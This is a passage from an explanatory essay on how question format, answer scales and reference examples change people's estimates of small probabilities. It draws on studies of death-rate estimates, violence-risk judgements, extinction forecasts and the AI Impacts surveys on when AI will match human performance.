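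The highest of these rates for diabetes is 109 times the lowest. Someone who asked only for the number of survivors would report that people overestimate how deadly diabetes is by a factor of seven, while someone who asked for survivors per death would report that they underestimate it by a factor of 15. For cancer, the implied rates ran from 160 to 21,749 per 100,000, all below the true figure of 37,500. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was widest for car accidents, at a factor of about 220, and the narrowest gap was about tenfold.

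The ranking of the conditions changed much less from format to format. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.83 between any two formats, and 0.82 to 0.86 between each format and the official statistics. Dental problems came last in every format, and cancer, strokes and heart attacks were always among the top four.

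The middle of the list was less stable. Car accidents ranked fourth deadliest when people estimated a death rate but ninth when they estimated survivors per death. Measles ranked ninth when people estimated the number of deaths and 17th when they estimated the number of survivors. These rankings are based on group averages, which can produce a sensible order even when the group's members disagree a good deal. Among people who estimated survivors per death, the correlation between two people's rankings averaged only 0.34, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 in the other groups.

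Fischhoff and MacGregor considered several explanations for the gaps, but none accounted for all of them. Thinking about survivors might make a condition seem less deadly. This would fit a finding, cited by Schneider and colleagues, that people are more willing to accept a treatment when told its 95% survival rate than when told its 5% fatality rate. But the two questions about survivors produced the highest and the lowest death rates. People might also avoid writing very large numbers. That would explain why they put the survivors of diabetes at 600,000 instead of 4.46 million, but people who estimated survivors per death wrote numbers that were too large.

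The researchers also asked which wording felt most natural. People preferred the two questions about deaths, which had produced somewhat more accurate answers. This suggests that some of the error came from translating a familiar idea into an unfamiliar form. People may also have no single belief about how deadly diabetes is, and instead know slightly different things about deaths and survivors.

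### A finer scale for violence

Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, danger, and coercion*, varied the answer scale. They showed young adults descriptions of imaginary psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone else, whether the patient was dangerous, and whether the authorities should use coercion to ensure treatment. People who gave a patient a higher probability of violence were also more inclined to call the patient dangerous and to favour coercion, but the probabilities depended heavily on which answer scale people used. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the study with forensic clinicians, who assess patients for the courts.

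Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, replaced the imaginary patients with summaries of real cases. The forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who took part judged the same kinds of patients less likely to be violent when the scale offered finer steps among the small probabilities.

The effect persisted when the researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities, and when they first taught the clinicians how to make such judgements. Lichtenstein and colleagues had earlier tried to correct a different error by explaining it, with little success. They told 29 people that vivid or well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are, gave examples, and asked them to improve on earlier students' answers. On average, 54% of this group got closer to the truth than the earlier answer, compared with 52% of a group that had heard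 no explanation.

The clinicians' results are relevant to whether AI specialists would be less affected by the 1-in-X format than the public was. Forensic clinicians judge whether patients will become violent as part of their job, yet a change of scale still changed their estimates. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews nine studies that compare experts with the public and finds little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. However, the clinicians had to produce a new number for each patient and had no remembered figure to convert.

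The choice of scale could determine whether a patient is detained. If a hospital detained everyone with at least a 10% chance of violence, a clinician who wrote 10% on one form and 4% on another would have the same patient detained on the first form but not the second. The wording of the estimate matters too. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes an earlier finding that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than when they read that violence was "20% likely". The usual explanation is that people find it easier to picture 20 violent patients than a percentage.

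### Reading the scale for clues

A plausible explanation for all these results is that people who don't have a number in mind use the range of the scale to judge what a normal answer is. Suppose one form offers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and another offers 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and "more than 40%". A clinician who vaguely thinks a patient is fairly low-risk may assume that the form's designer knew the usual range of answers and spaced the options to fit. "Fairly low" might then be 20% on the first form. On the second, it might be 2%, because most of the options are 10% or less, which suggests that most patients belong there.

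People can reasonably infer plausible answers from the range of a scale. A chart for recording adults' heights wouldn't go up to ten metres, for example, so a person filling one in can learn something about adults' heights from where it stops. Lichtenstein and colleagues encouraged this inference when they asked students how many times likelier one cause of death was than another. They printed a scale from 1 to 1,000,000 and said it offered "an idea of the kinds of numbers you might want to use". The students judged death from a car accident to be 356 times as likely as death from diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. The researchers didn't test a shorter scale, so we can't tell whether this one encouraged such large answers.

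The starting figures of 50,000 and 1,000 probably worked in a similar way, by suggesting how large these death tolls tend to be. The diabetes results fit this explanation less well. People who read that 36,000 die of diabetes guessed too few survivors, as expected if the smaller number pulled their answers down. But people who read that 4.5 million have the disease guessed only an eighth of the true number of deaths, when the larger number should have pulled their answers too high. Fischhoff and MacGregor point out that with several figures on the page, it is hard to know which one served as the anchor. Their experiment supports the broader idea that people build an answer from whatever the question contains, but it is not good evidence for the specific claim about the range of a scale.

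Even the violence results may have a simpler explanation. On a scale that goes up in tens, a clinician who thinks the chance is 3% has to choose 0% or 10%, and she may be reluctant to choose 0%. The coarse scale would then have raised her reported estimate, and the finer one would have let her report what she actually thought. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look at patients whom clinicians rate at around 40% on the coarse scale. Adding more options below 10% should not change these ratings if rounding near zero fully explains the results, but should lower them if clinicians take cues from the scale.

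Some people may also choose a position on the page and pay less attention to the number beside it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes asking two cancer specialists to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable because the line gave them so little to go on. When they had to put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look nice. This observation involved only two people and no comparison group, but it shows how a form's layout can affect answers even when it carries no information about the risk.

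The researchers then added more numbers to the scale, along with words such as "improbable", and the specialists found it much easier to use. But the scale put "improbable" at about 15%, based on how people in earlier tests had understood it, while the two cancer doctors took it to mean 5% or less. Cancer doctors seldom tell a patient that something is impossible, so they use "improbable" instead.

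The ten examples in the extinction survey could have worked as a scale in the same way. Respondents given a percentage box may assume that they should enter a number between 1 and 100, a range of only two orders of magnitude. The examples covered nearly seven, so a respondent could reasonably conclude that the researchers expected some very small numbers. This explains a large drop in estimates better than anchoring on any single example does, but it doesn't explain a median below the lowest probability on the list.

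### Where extinction differs

Because diabetes has a known death rate, Fischhoff and MacGregor could see what happens to a format effect when people learn the true rate. In a second experiment, they asked new participants about ten of the conditions, then showed them the correct answers. About an hour later, after unrelated tasks, they unexpectedly asked the participants to recall those answers.

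At first, the people who estimated the number of survivors put the death rate for the typical condition nearly six times too high, and those who estimated survivors per death put it about six times too low, so the two groups differed by a factor of 37. After one quick look at the correct answers, they tried to recall them. The gap shrank to a factor of less than 4, although people remembered the exact figure only about one time in six.

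Nobody can give people the true rate of extinction, so the nearest substitute is a reference scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss an early proposal for a scale with familiar events as markers, and warn that it should use only events that people already put in the right order. A scale that used both botulism and lightning as markers would confuse students who believed that botulism kills more people. Nobody could check whether people put extinction in the right place on such a scale.

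These experiments also can't show how large a format effect on extinction estimates should be. Their effects ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 220, far below the factor of 750,000 in the extinction survey. Everyday knowledge limits how wrong people can be about a common disease. Almost everyone knows somebody who has lived with diabetes for years, and many people know somebody who has died of it, so an answer of 90% or 1 in 15 million would seem absurd. People know very little about extinction that would rule out either number.

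The effects may be larger when people know less, since the starting figure made the most difference for the rarest causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people were much better at judging how often English words appear in print, and that their estimates tracked the true ratios even when these ran into the thousands. They suggest this may be because people see far more words in a day than deaths. If so, extinction should be harder to judge than any of the 41 causes, since nobody has seen a case. But this pattern was found among familiar dangers, and the experiments don't show that it extends to an event with no precedent.

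The stable rankings may not extend to catastrophes either. People can rank cancer above mumps in any format because they have heard of many cases of both. They have no such experience of human extinction from different causes, so researchers would have to test separately whether rankings of catastrophes also stay the same when the format changes. Even if they did, there would be no death statistics to reveal an error like the one about accidents and stroke.

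Without such statistics, a researcher can only check whether someone's answers are consistent. Wright and colleagues compare this with checking a ruler. A metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives the same wrong measurement every time, while an elastic one gives a different measurement each time. Answering 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another is like measuring with the elastic ruler. But in the forecasting studies they describe, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better at matching how often the events happened. Persuading someone to give the same extinction estimate in both formats would remove the contradiction, but it might not make the estimate more accurate.

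## Which formats give more accurate small probabilities

To test whether a question format helps people estimate small probabilities, researchers can ask about rare events whose rates appear in public records, since estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against the truth. They can assign people to formats at random and see which group's estimates are closer to the recorded rates. Karger described this approach to 80,000 Hours, using deaths from lightning and falling fridges as examples. He called the lack of evidence on how to ask such questions "a gaping hole in research".

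### Testing a format on known risks

The natural measure of error is the number of orders of magnitude between an estimate and the recorded rate. In Karger's bee-sting exercise, the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. His interviewer first guessed less than 1 in a million, which was at least 1.3 orders of magnitude too low. Her second guess, made after she heard the figure for lightning, was off by 0.15 orders of magnitude.

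A real test would ask hundreds of people, give only half of them the lightning figure, and repeat the comparison for dozens of risks. It could also vary how long people think, since Karger says researchers don't know whether careful reasoning gives better estimates than an off-the-cuff answer.

Even when a risk is known, the question must state the period it covers. The interviewer asked whether Karger meant the risk of dying from a sting over a lifetime, and his reply mixed yearly data with the risk to "a given person". If 1 in 50,000 is a lifetime risk, as the lightning figure in the extinction survey was, the risk in any one year is roughly 1 in 4 million. A respondent who assumed he meant a single year and answered "less than 1 in a million" would have been right, but a researcher using the lifetime figure would have marked her wrong by a factor of 20.

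The choice of risks matters too, because a format that lowers every answer will seem to improve accuracy on any risk that people overestimate. The Oregon students who were given 50,000 car deaths as a reference point overestimated deaths from botulism and underestimated deaths from stroke. A format that divided all their answers by ten would have seemed more accurate for botulism and less accurate for stroke.

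| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Error, in orders of magnitude | Error after dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.3 too high | 1.3 too high |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.1 too high | 0.9 too low |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 1.3 too low | 2.3 too low |

Across all three causes, the format would have increased the average error from 1.2 to 1.5, but a researcher who asked only about botulism would conclude that it had removed an order of magnitude of error. A format that helps should raise answers that are too low and lower those that are too high, as the lightning figure did when it raised the interviewer's estimate for stings.

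The Forecasting Research Institute has begun an experiment of this kind, led by Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on events with low and middling probabilities. When Karger described it in September 2024, the team had forecasts from a few hundred people. Some formats had produced more accurate answers to the low-probability questions than others, but he warned that the result might not hold up. He didn't name the better formats or say how much they helped.

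These early results suggest that format affects accuracy, but they don't show that people should use reference scales. Karger wanted follow-up experiments to test whether reference events improve people's answers or anchor people on worse ones.

### Why ordinary forecasting practice teaches so little

Much of what researchers know about improving forecasts comes from tournaments on geopolitical questions. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four such tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which a US intelligence research agency supported five university teams. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the research on superforecasters was meant to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly, and was never meant to estimate the chances of extreme events.

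Forecasters in a tournament learn from their scores, and the usual scores barely change from one small probability to another. The squared error is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The Brier score in Karger and colleagues is twice this number, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

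| Forecast | Squared error, no event | Squared error, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If the rare event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a squared error 0.0001 higher than a forecast of one in a million. Moving from 60% to 61% on an ordinary event that then happens reduces the squared error by about 80 times as much. A forecaster who wants a higher ranking therefore has almost no reason to consider whether a remote risk is 1% or one in a million. If the rare event does happen, the two squared errors differ by only 2%, although one forecast was 10,000 times as high as the other.

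Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score because it separates these two forecasters by 9.2 points when the event happens. In that case, it also gives anyone who said zero an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. This is harsh on people who type 0% when they mean "tiny". A tournament could set a minimum answer, but forecasters might then treat it as a hint about what to say.

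The logarithmic score gives more weight to surprises, but they remain just as rare. Suppose Ann gives each of many independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and Bob gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance. If Ann is right, the chance that none of the events happens falls to 5% only when there are about 3,000 of them. If Bob is right, the chance that at least one of those 3,000 happens is about 3%. A researcher with 3,000 questions could therefore choose Bob's estimate if nothing happens and Ann's if anything does, and be wrong no more than 5% of the time.

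The XPT had 172 questions. Even if Ann were right, there would be an 84% chance that none of the events in a set that size would happen. Real catastrophes also share causes, so 3,000 questions about them would provide less information than 3,000 independent ones.

The two scores can also rank Ann and Bob differently. If exactly one of the 3,000 events happens, Ann's squared errors add up to 1.00100 and Bob's to 0.99998, so Bob still has the better squared-error score. But Ann has the better logarithmic score, −9.9 compared with Bob's −11.5.

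Questions about known death rates avoid this problem because each person in the country counts as a trial. A yearly risk of 1 in 4 million produces about 80 deaths among 330 million Americans, so one year of records is enough for a decent estimate. Simulated worlds, where Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise, also avoid it because the programmer sets the true probability. If an imaginary reactor has a 1-in-50,000 chance of failure, the programmer can reveal that number as soon as people have answered.

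Researchers could also reward people for predicting other people's forecasts, as the XPT did for its long-range questions. Karger described an experiment with three groups of 500 members of the public. One group was unpaid, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The questions resolved quickly, so the researchers could compare all three groups' forecasts with the actual outcomes. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, by about the same amount. This method gives quick feedback on questions about 2100, but it can't help researchers choose a format, because if percentages lead superforecasters to answer ten times too high, people who predict those answers well will also be ten times too high.

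Some scholars want a score that penalises underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues disagree, and would rather ask forecasters for their honest beliefs and let policymakers decide afterwards how cautious to be. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, the researchers would educate them rather than inflate the forecasts, because inflating them would damage forecasters' credibility.

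### Finer scales and smaller steps

The simplest remedy is to give people more room near zero on the response scale. One reason they need it is the "end-of-scale effect" described in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. When the true probability is close to zero, errors can go far above it but not far below, so estimates tend to be too high. On a percentage scale, someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low but almost 100 points too high. On a logarithmic scale, the same person can miss by a factor of ten in either direction.

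The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, whose Early Warning Project assesses the risk of mass atrocities, cites a study of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year geopolitical forecasting experiment. Researchers rounded the forecasts to match the categories that US intelligence analysts use, such as "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%. The rounded forecasts were significantly less accurate than the originals. This is a good argument against coarse categories, but the researchers rounded answers that people had already given, so the study doesn't show that letting people enter more decimal places would improve their estimates.

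Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test whether top forecasters can make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities. This matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the second number as if it were the first. Commenting on the plan, Stan Pinsent replied that he expects people to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances that small.

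Pinsent also suggested asking respondents to choose an order of magnitude first, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrow it down. This makes people consider the rough size of the number before its exact value, and it doesn't require them to know anything about lightning. But people may treat the menu of ranges as a clue to what a normal answer is. Researchers could test this by giving one group a menu that stops at 1 in 10,000 and another group a menu that continues to 1 in a billion. If the second group gives lower estimates for bee stings, the range of the menu is affecting people's answers.

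Frequencies don't solve the problem either. When van der Gaag and colleagues asked their two cancer specialists to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, the specialists found it very hard or impossible, because the cancer is uncommon in the Netherlands. A respondent would have to imagine a million versions of the coming century to picture a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

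### Breaking the event into parts

Karger and colleagues propose tree diagrams that split an unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. A forecaster might estimate a 1-in-10 chance of a great-power war, a 1-in-20 chance that such a war becomes a large nuclear exchange, and a 1-in-500 chance that the exchange kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, without her having to estimate any probability below 1 in 500.

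Breaking an event into parts can introduce errors. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original experiments behind a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every separate path to it. They found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Karger and colleagues warn that splitting an event can also raise estimates, because the probabilities people give to the separate ways it could happen sometimes add up to more than the probability they give to the whole event.

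Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, also suggested asking about several thresholds between a 10% loss of population and extinction. The XPT's main thresholds were a 10% loss and extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, or a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99% when they answered the extinction question. With more thresholds, someone who had just estimated the chance of losing 99% of humanity would have to consider how likely the remaining 80 million people were to dwindle to fewer than 5,000.

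Karger and colleagues also propose fixing the probability and asking people for the outcome. For example, people might give the lowest pandemic death toll they consider less than 1% likely to be reached, and then the lowest they consider less than 0.1% likely. The researcher supplies the tiny probabilities, so people don't have to produce them. This format suits death tolls, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so the researcher would have to ask for a date instead.

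### Comparing risks instead of estimating them

People may find it easier to say which of two events is more likely than to give a number for either. Morris suggests naming a comparison event, such as death by lightning, and asking whether the risk is higher or lower. With a list of ten events in order of probability, four such questions are enough to place extinction on the list. But this method gives only a range. If someone puts extinction between death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million), the ends of that range differ by a factor of 33.

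*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* gives one reason to expect comparisons to be dependable: small random changes in how likely something feels seldom reverse the order of two events. But it also cites overwhelming evidence that people's comparisons break basic rules of probability. Checking for such mistakes takes a lot of work, since just five basic events can combine in 32 ways, which makes 496 pairs to compare.

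Lotteries are an older form of comparison. The researcher asks whether a person would rather win a prize if the event happens or if they draw the winning ticket from a known number of tickets, then changes that number until the person has no preference. Van der Gaag and colleagues found that their specialists struggled to imagine some of these lotteries because the situations were so rare or would have been unethical. The method was also far too slow for the thousands of probabilities the team needed.

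Choices and estimates can also err in opposite directions. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people in repeated settings tend to overestimate rare events when judging their probability but give them too little weight when choosing. Its field study found that people thought the risk was lower immediately after a suicide bombing, yet behaved more cautiously. So a lottery might give a lower number than a direct question without being any more accurate. A lottery on extinction has the added problem that nobody would be alive to collect the prize.

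### Asking twice and showing people the gap

A researcher could ask for the same probability as a percentage and as a 1-in-X chance, then show the respondent how far apart the two answers are. Someone who had answered 5% and 1 in 1 million would learn that her first answer was 50,000 times her second, and would have to choose one of them or a number in between. Pinsent proposed a similar check for related risks. If a forecaster puts the probability of extinction from any biological cause at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the researcher would point out that she is attributing 80% of the risk to natural pandemics and ask whether she means it.

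This method would identify people who don't realise what they have written, but the researcher could create agreement by hinting at which answer to change. If the screen says "Your first answer was 50,000 times higher", many people will lower it. Researchers can check for this by using known risks, such as bee stings. If people's revised estimates move closer to 1 in 50,000, whether they started above or below it, the method improves accuracy. If they all settle near the lower of their two answers, it only makes them consistent.

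The order of the two questions also matters, because people may remember their first answer and convert it to the other format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They gave 1,147 people seven surveys and asked each person the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth, with the formats swapped. Their questions were about continuous quantities, not rare events, but the same design would work for questions about deaths from lightning.

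### A fairer list of examples

Several people in the follow-up to the extinction survey chose the lowest number on the list, so a balanced list should extend well past any plausible answer and cover each order of magnitude equally. It should also mix everyday events with large disasters, so that people don't learn to associate one kind of event with one range of numbers. Ritchie's table has some useful candidates for the list, including a roll of seven with two dice (about 1 in 6), a royal flush in five cards (about 1 in 650,000) and a supernova close enough to cause significant biological effects in a given year (about 1 in 600 million).

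The same table shows why the list should use recorded rates. Ritchie puts the chance of a major failure on the next Space Shuttle launch at about 1 in 200, based on experience, while the eventual goal was 1 in a million. A list that used the goal would have understated the risk by a factor of 5,000 and led people to believe that complex machines almost never fail.

A balanced list of example risks can still influence answers, because a respondent with no idea of the probability may choose the middle of the list. If the examples are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000, the middle is about 1 in 45. If they extend to 1 in a billion, it is about 1 in 45,000. The safest approach is to use several lists that end at different probabilities and report how much the answers vary. The best list would be the one that most improves estimates of known risks that aren't on it,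 including risks people underestimate.

### From lightning to extinction

One objection to all these tests is that skill at estimating lightning deaths may not carry over to events that have never happened. Karger partly agrees. He said that before their conversation his interviewer knew neither the risk of death by lightning nor the risk of extinction through AI, so she was similarly uncertain about both. But lightning deaths have a base rate, and last year's total is a good guide to this year's, whereas extinction has no base rate.

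The objection is strongest against training. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to get people to apply what they learn in one subject to another, even when the subjects differ only superficially. A forecaster who has practised on simulated reactors may get better only at simulated reactors. Training on known risks could even do harm, because after twenty questions whose answers all lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, people may expect the answer for extinction to lie there too. Including questions about more common events would help.

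The objection is weaker against tests of format, because these don't require people to learn anything from the risk of lightning. An estimate can be wrong because someone knows little about the event, or because they have a reasonable idea of the risk but write the wrong number for it. Tests on known risks can find formats that cause the second kind of error. If people given a percentage box put the risk from bee stings at 1%, which is 500 times too high, there is good reason to distrust the estimates they enter in the same box for extinction. A format that passes the test would not fix the first kind of error, because people would know no more about extinction than before.

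Karger suggests testing question formats in stages, working up to questions about extinction. After asking about deaths from lightning this year, researchers could ask for the chance that a random person will die from lightning in 50 years' time. The base rate still helps with that question, but technology may change it. A harder test could use past technologies that had no failure record when they were first used, such as the Space Shuttle. Researchers would describe a machine less famous than the Shuttle as it looked before its first use, ask people how often it would fail, and compare their answers with its later record. If the same format gave the most accurate estimates at each stage, researchers would have a better reason to use it for extinction than they now have for using percentages. Karger says the XPT used percentages because they were the standard approach.

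In the meantime, he advises anyone who uses these forecasts in a model to allow for more uncertainty, because the numbers may reflect the question format rather than what people believe.

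## Asking for a probability by a date or a date for a probability

Researchers who want to know when people expect an event can name a date and ask how likely the event is by then (a fixed-year question), or name a probability and ask by what date the event is that likely (a fixed-probability question). Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that people will live on Mars by 2050 should answer "10%" when asked about 2050, and "2050" when asked for the date with a 10% chance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has put both versions to AI researchers, and the answers to the two versions don't match.

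### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, inviting researchers who had recently published in leading venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, which ran in December 2024 and had its results released in September 2026.

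| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 1,580 | 10% |

The last response rate is based on 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found the names.

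Low response rates make it harder to say what AI researchers in general believe, but they matter much less for comparing question formats, because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random among the people who replied. Half got fixed-year questions and half got fixed-probability questions, and each person kept the same version throughout the survey.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone puts it into practice, with the assumption that no major disruption interrupts scientific work. This question is not about catastrophe, and the surveys' separate questions about extinction ask for probabilities rather than dates.

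### Twenty years or forty?

Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* These were the medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Fixed-year question | Median answer | Fixed-probability question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
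| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

Researchers asked for a date put a 50% chance 20 years away, at the median, while the answers of researchers asked for a probability implied 40 years. For a 10% chance, the medians were 5 and 10 years, respectively.

The same thing happened with narrower questions, such as when machines could take over the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. In the fixed-year group, only about half thought the chance would be 50% or more by 2043. This comparison counts the people on each side of the same point, so it needs no statistical model.

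### Turning three answers into a curve

Most of the published results use a model, because three answers per person don't give a probability for every year, and the two groups answered about different points. The researchers first fit a curve for each respondent that shows the probability rising over time. The curve comes from the gamma family, which has one number that controls its shape and another that stretches it along the time axis. They choose the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and those in the respondent's three answers.

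The median fixed-probability answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. A respondent whose beliefs followed this curve would have answered the fixed-year questions with about 24% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. The people who were asked those questions gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. The format therefore changed the probability by a factor of 2.4 at ten years and about 1.6 at twenty and forty (0.4 and 0.2 orders of magnitude).

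Many respondents' answers don't fit so neatly, because a gamma curve can match any two points exactly but not every set of three. Adamczewski found some very poor fits. One person put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but on her fitted curve it was 99.98%. He refitted everyone's answers with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the overall forecast hardly changed.

The researchers pool the curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. If five people's curves give 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% for a given year, the pooled forecast for that year is 50%. Averaging the dates instead would let very late dates distort the result. In 2023, the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20.

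By this method, the 2023 fixed-probability group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the fixed-year group after 34, or in about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally and published a single forecast of 2047. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement is still real, because both surveys combined the same two versions, but anyone comparing surveys that used different versions could mistake a format effect for a change of mind.

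The effect has gone in the same direction each time, but its size varies. In a statistical model of the 2016 answers that also accounted for gender, seniority, citations and region, the fixed-probability version shortened the forecast time to HLMI by about 29%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 57% reduction in a separate 2019 survey. These reductions equal 0.15 and 0.37 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.3 for the factor of two in 2023. In 2016, the region where researchers took their first degree mattered more than the question format. Those with first degrees from North America expected to wait almost three times as long as those with first degrees from Asia.

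### Which version to believe

Nobody knows which question format gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research when they designed the 2016 survey, so they averaged the two. The later surveys did the same.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that people start with a rough date they are unsure about. A researcher whose best guess is 20 years will write "20" when asked for the 50% point. But when asked for the chance within 20 years, she thinks about everything that could go wrong and writes 30%. Both answers come from the same rough date, and her doubt affects whichever number she has to supply.

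Respondents may also take clues from the questions, as they did from the answer scales in the experiments on violence. Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Someone who doubts this has to write a huge number of years, as a few people apparently did, since the mean answer was 457,000 years. In the fixed-year version, they can write 0%. If the fixed-probability wording leads even some doubters to give a much earlier date, the group will seem to expect HLMI sooner.

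A single forecast date in the news may depend on how the question was asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of managing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. If the institute had instead asked a similar group for the chance by 2030, the AI Impacts results suggest the median answer would have been below 50%.

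### All tasks or all jobs

AI Impacts found a larger gap in the pooled dates for a 50% chance when it changed the description of the event. It asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
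| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023 the respondents expected to wait 24 years for machines that can do all tasks and 93 years for machines that can do all occupations, a difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude. Switching between asking for the probability by a fixed year and asking for the year at a fixed probability produced about half that difference.

The gap is odd because jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. Full automation of labor could come before HLMI if some tasks belong to no job, but it is hard to see how it could come 69 years later.

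Some of the gap may be a pure format effect. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case probably makes the automation of all occupations seem further off.

But the two questions also differ in substance, because only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A respondent who thinks a war might stop AI research in 2035 can ignore that possibility and still give an early date for HLMI, but she has to allow for it in her date for full automation.

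Disruption is unlikely to explain everything. In Adamczewski's table, the chance of full automation under the original method reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance that something halts progress by about 2050. They might, but the XPT's experts, a different group, gave only a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100.

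In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two more possible explanations for the gap, based on their experience of testing the questions. Some people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may answer about when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them not to. These respondents would be forecasting a different event, for which a later date is reasonable. The researchers say they don't know what causes the gap, and nobody seems to have run the versions that would show how much each explanation contributes, such as the occupations question without the four jobs before it.

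Readers usually see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for all tasks, and one gave both. He would rather merge the two questions into one forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. That avoids choosing between them, but if the questions describe different events, the merged date isn't a forecast of either one.

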